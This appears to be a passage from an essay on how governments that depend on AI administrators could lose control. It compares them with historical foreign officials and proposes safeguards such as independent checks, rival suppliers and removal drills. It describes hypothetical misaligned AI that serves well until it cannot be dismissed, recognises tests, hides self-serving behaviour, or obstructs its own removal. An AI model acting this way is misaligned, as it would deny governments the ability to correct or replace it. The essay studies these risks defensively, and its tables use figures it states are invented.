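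OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates its popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes how some subscribers prepared for the loss. Software developers could still use the original after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

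A small group of users thus delayed the removal by six months, even though newer models were available. A tax system would inspire less affection, but people who receive their benefits on time might also protest if a government switched it off. They would have allies, such as the bloc of "AI-loyalists" Jedlička imagines, whose jobs depend on the technology. Chinese bankers once had similar reasons to support Aglen. Such protests would raise S for any politician who feared them.

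The supplier made the final decision to remove the model, and the users had no say in it. A government could likewise lose an AI administrator it wanted to keep, much as Milner's mission feared that good British officials would choose to leave Egypt.

### Rival suppliers and no gunboats

An AI company cannot send warships if a finance ministry cancels its contract. Its home government might threaten trade restrictions, but L should usually be far smaller than it was for Egypt in 1882.

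Governments can also copy software, unlike a human administrator such as Robert Hart. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as the Llama and DeepSeek models that Jedlička mentions, so a government could keep using one after its developer lost interest. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so to be sure of keeping access, a government would need a contract that gave it a stored copy and the right to run it.

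The replacement could also be a rival company's AI. If it does the work almost as well, N stays close to F however much officials have forgotten. The new system would need the old one's records, including past decisions and the reasons for them. A government that lets its supplier keep these records in a form nobody else can read gives up much of this advantage.

The figures in this table are invented.

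| Situation | F | N | L | S | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI, officials still skilled | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Better AI, officials equally skilled | 14 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Better AI, officials out of practice | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Better AI, rival system ready | 14 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Rival system ready, but the AI can obstruct its removal | 14 | 13 | 20 | 2 | 23 |

If a rival system is ready to take over, the government can remove an AI more easily than when it first arrived, even if officials can no longer do the work themselves. The government then depends on AI in general but not on any particular system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and a government that can still choose between suppliers has not reached that point.

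This protection fails if the rival has the same fault. Developers use similar training methods and much of the same data, so two companies' systems could be misaligned in similar ways. The protection also fails if the AI can prevent the switch. The Chinese and Ottoman governments feared reprisal from foreign navies, but here the AI administrator itself would pose that threat.

### From dependence to takeover

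A government that cannot collect taxes without AI is dependent on it, but may still get everything it asks for. For that dependence to lead to a takeover, the AI must have aims that conflict with the government's and use its position to pursue them, and the government must be unable to stop it in time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not develop the connection between gradual disempowerment and takeover, as one of its co-authors concedes in an online discussion of the paper. The co-author cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it seems likely to make a takeover easier.

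Foreign administrators also had their own aims, such as keeping bondholders paid and keeping their posts. Aglen refused a government order, but he had no soldiers, and his chief secretary was willing to replace him. An AI that paid the police, managed the army's supplies and read ministers' messages could resist in ways that Aglen couldn't. If thousands of copies of the same model ran different departments, they might also share the same aims, which would leave the government with no cooperative deputy to promote.

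Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider the opposite case, in which AI depends on people. In their model, some AI systems use part of their resources to serve people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Copies of the same system share weaknesses, so a single failure can disable many at once, and people then help decide which to restore. If people mostly restore the systems that have served them, helpful systems can spread even though they have fewer resources left for copying themselves.

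This advantage disappears if people cannot tell which systems have been helpful, or if the systems can recover without human help. People may also neglect to identify the helpful systems, because doing so takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. None of this requires an AI to plan anything, because systems that multiply faster become more common.

The Ottoman debt administration was in a similar position when it needed Ottoman police and patrol ships to stop smugglers. Lo and Zhao derived their results mathematically rather than by observing AI in use, but the results suggest keeping control of something the AI needs, such as its electricity, its computers or permission to restart.

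### What good service can prove

A misaligned AI that cannot yet prevent its removal has good reason to work well. Cheating early would get it removed, whereas good work would bring it more responsibility, make its users more dependent and leave its human rivals less skilled. Its record would look much like that of an honest system.

Suppose a government is 90 per cent confident that its AI is well aligned (the figures are invented). It sees a 5 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned and careless, and would do visible harm in one month out of twenty. It sees another 5 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned but patient, and would serve perfectly until nobody could remove it. The AI then works perfectly for 100 months.

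| Type of AI | Probability at the start | Chance of 100 perfect months | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Misaligned and careless | 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Misaligned and patient | 5% | 100% | 5.3% |

After more than eight years of excellent service, the AI is almost certainly not the careless system, but it is slightly more likely to be the patient one. The government has good reason to trust it with next month's tax returns, but has learned almost nothing about what it would do if it could no longer be dismissed.

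Christiano saw the same problem in choosing systems that "seem nice", since influence-seeking systems would then do best by seeming nice. Such a system could pass a test this way if it recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models sometimes consider that they may be being tested, though an honest system could suspect this too.

Harsher punishment does not reliably make AI systems comply. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, penalties must be strong enough that an AI does not gain from self-serving behaviour. But if they are too strong, it gains more by hiding that behaviour or evading control than by genuinely complying.

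But a well-aligned system would also serve honestly, which is a fair objection to treating good service as evidence of bad aims. If people treat a perfect record as a sign of cunning, no AI could ever be cleared of suspicion, and governments would reject the best administrators along with the worst. In the example, though, good service raises the probability that the AI is well aligned, and the remaining doubt was there from the beginning.

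Other evidence could separate the two. Testers can give an AI what looks like a real, unobserved chance to gain power, though this works only if the AI does not recognize the test. Researchers can also examine the computations inside a model for signs of hidden aims, but these methods are still imperfect.

An AI's help with its own replacement may be more informative. A well-aligned administrator should keep records that others can use, train its successors, report its own mistakes and warn ministers when they rely on it too much. Doing these things well would set back a patient misaligned system, because each would make it easier to remove. An AI that, like Hart, did little to prepare for its own departure should worry its employers. Full cooperation would not prove good aims, since the AI might be waiting for a better opportunity, but even insincere help would leave the government with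 usable records and trained successors.

### Safeguards and their costs

A government could pair officials with AI, as China's Salt Inspectorate paired Chinese and foreign officials, but an official who merely approves the AI's answers adds little protection. In a published letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) warn of automation bias, in which clinicians defer to AI even when it is wrong. To avoid this, officials would have to reach their own decision before seeing the AI's.

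They could do this for a random sample. If an AI assesses a million tax returns a year and people independently check 5 per cent of them at half an hour each, the work takes 25,000 hours, or about 16 full-time officials. This is cheap and would reveal common errors quickly, but it would be less effective against an AI that misused only a few important decisions. With 20 of these among the million, the sample would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and the official checking it would still have to recognise the misuse. The most important decisions therefore need a full human check every time, which would be slower and more expensive.

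Trained successors are harder to provide because skill requires practice. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. Judging by Huang and Vishnoi's model, how an office divides the work matters too. If every official delegates 90 per cent of cases, nobody keeps much skill, but if a tenth of the officials do all their work without AI, the office can delegate the same share and still keep a group of experts. The experts' cases would take longer and might contain more mistakes, and the taxpayers concerned could reasonably complain. The experts would also need good pay and prospects, or they would leave.

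A second supplier would keep N high without relying on human skill. The government could give it a tenth of the cases, compare its results with the main system's, and send disagreements to the human experts. It would have to pay for two systems, give both access to sensitive records, and forgo some of the discount it might get from a single large contract. The comparison would miss any fault the systems shared, so two suppliers that build their products on the same underlying model would offer little protection.

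Under a fixed term, an AI stays only if someone decides to keep it, rather than staying until someone objects. Fixed terms make suppliers less certain of future income, which may raise prices. A term is also useless if it is shorter than the time needed to install a replacement. Guatemala's commission showed that fixed terms can make it too easy to remove an honest investigator. If an AI examines ministers' contracts, ministers alone should not be able to end its mandate. Parliament could vote on renewal, as Solomon Islands' parliament could vote on ending the mission there, though members who profit from rigged tenders might vote against it.

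All these arrangements could fail when the government needs them, so it should practise removing the AI. The Nationalists learned what the Salt Inspectorate was worth only after closing it during a war. A tax authority could instead switch off its AI in one district for a week, at a quiet time of year, and let its officials or the second supplier take over. Some refunds would be late and a few mistakes would do real harm, so the authority should set aside money for compensation.

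The drill would let the government measure N and S directly instead of guessing. The drill could not show whether the AI would resist a real dismissal, because an AI willing to wait would cooperate with a test. The people running the drill should therefore be able to cut off the AI's access to payments, records and computers without its help.
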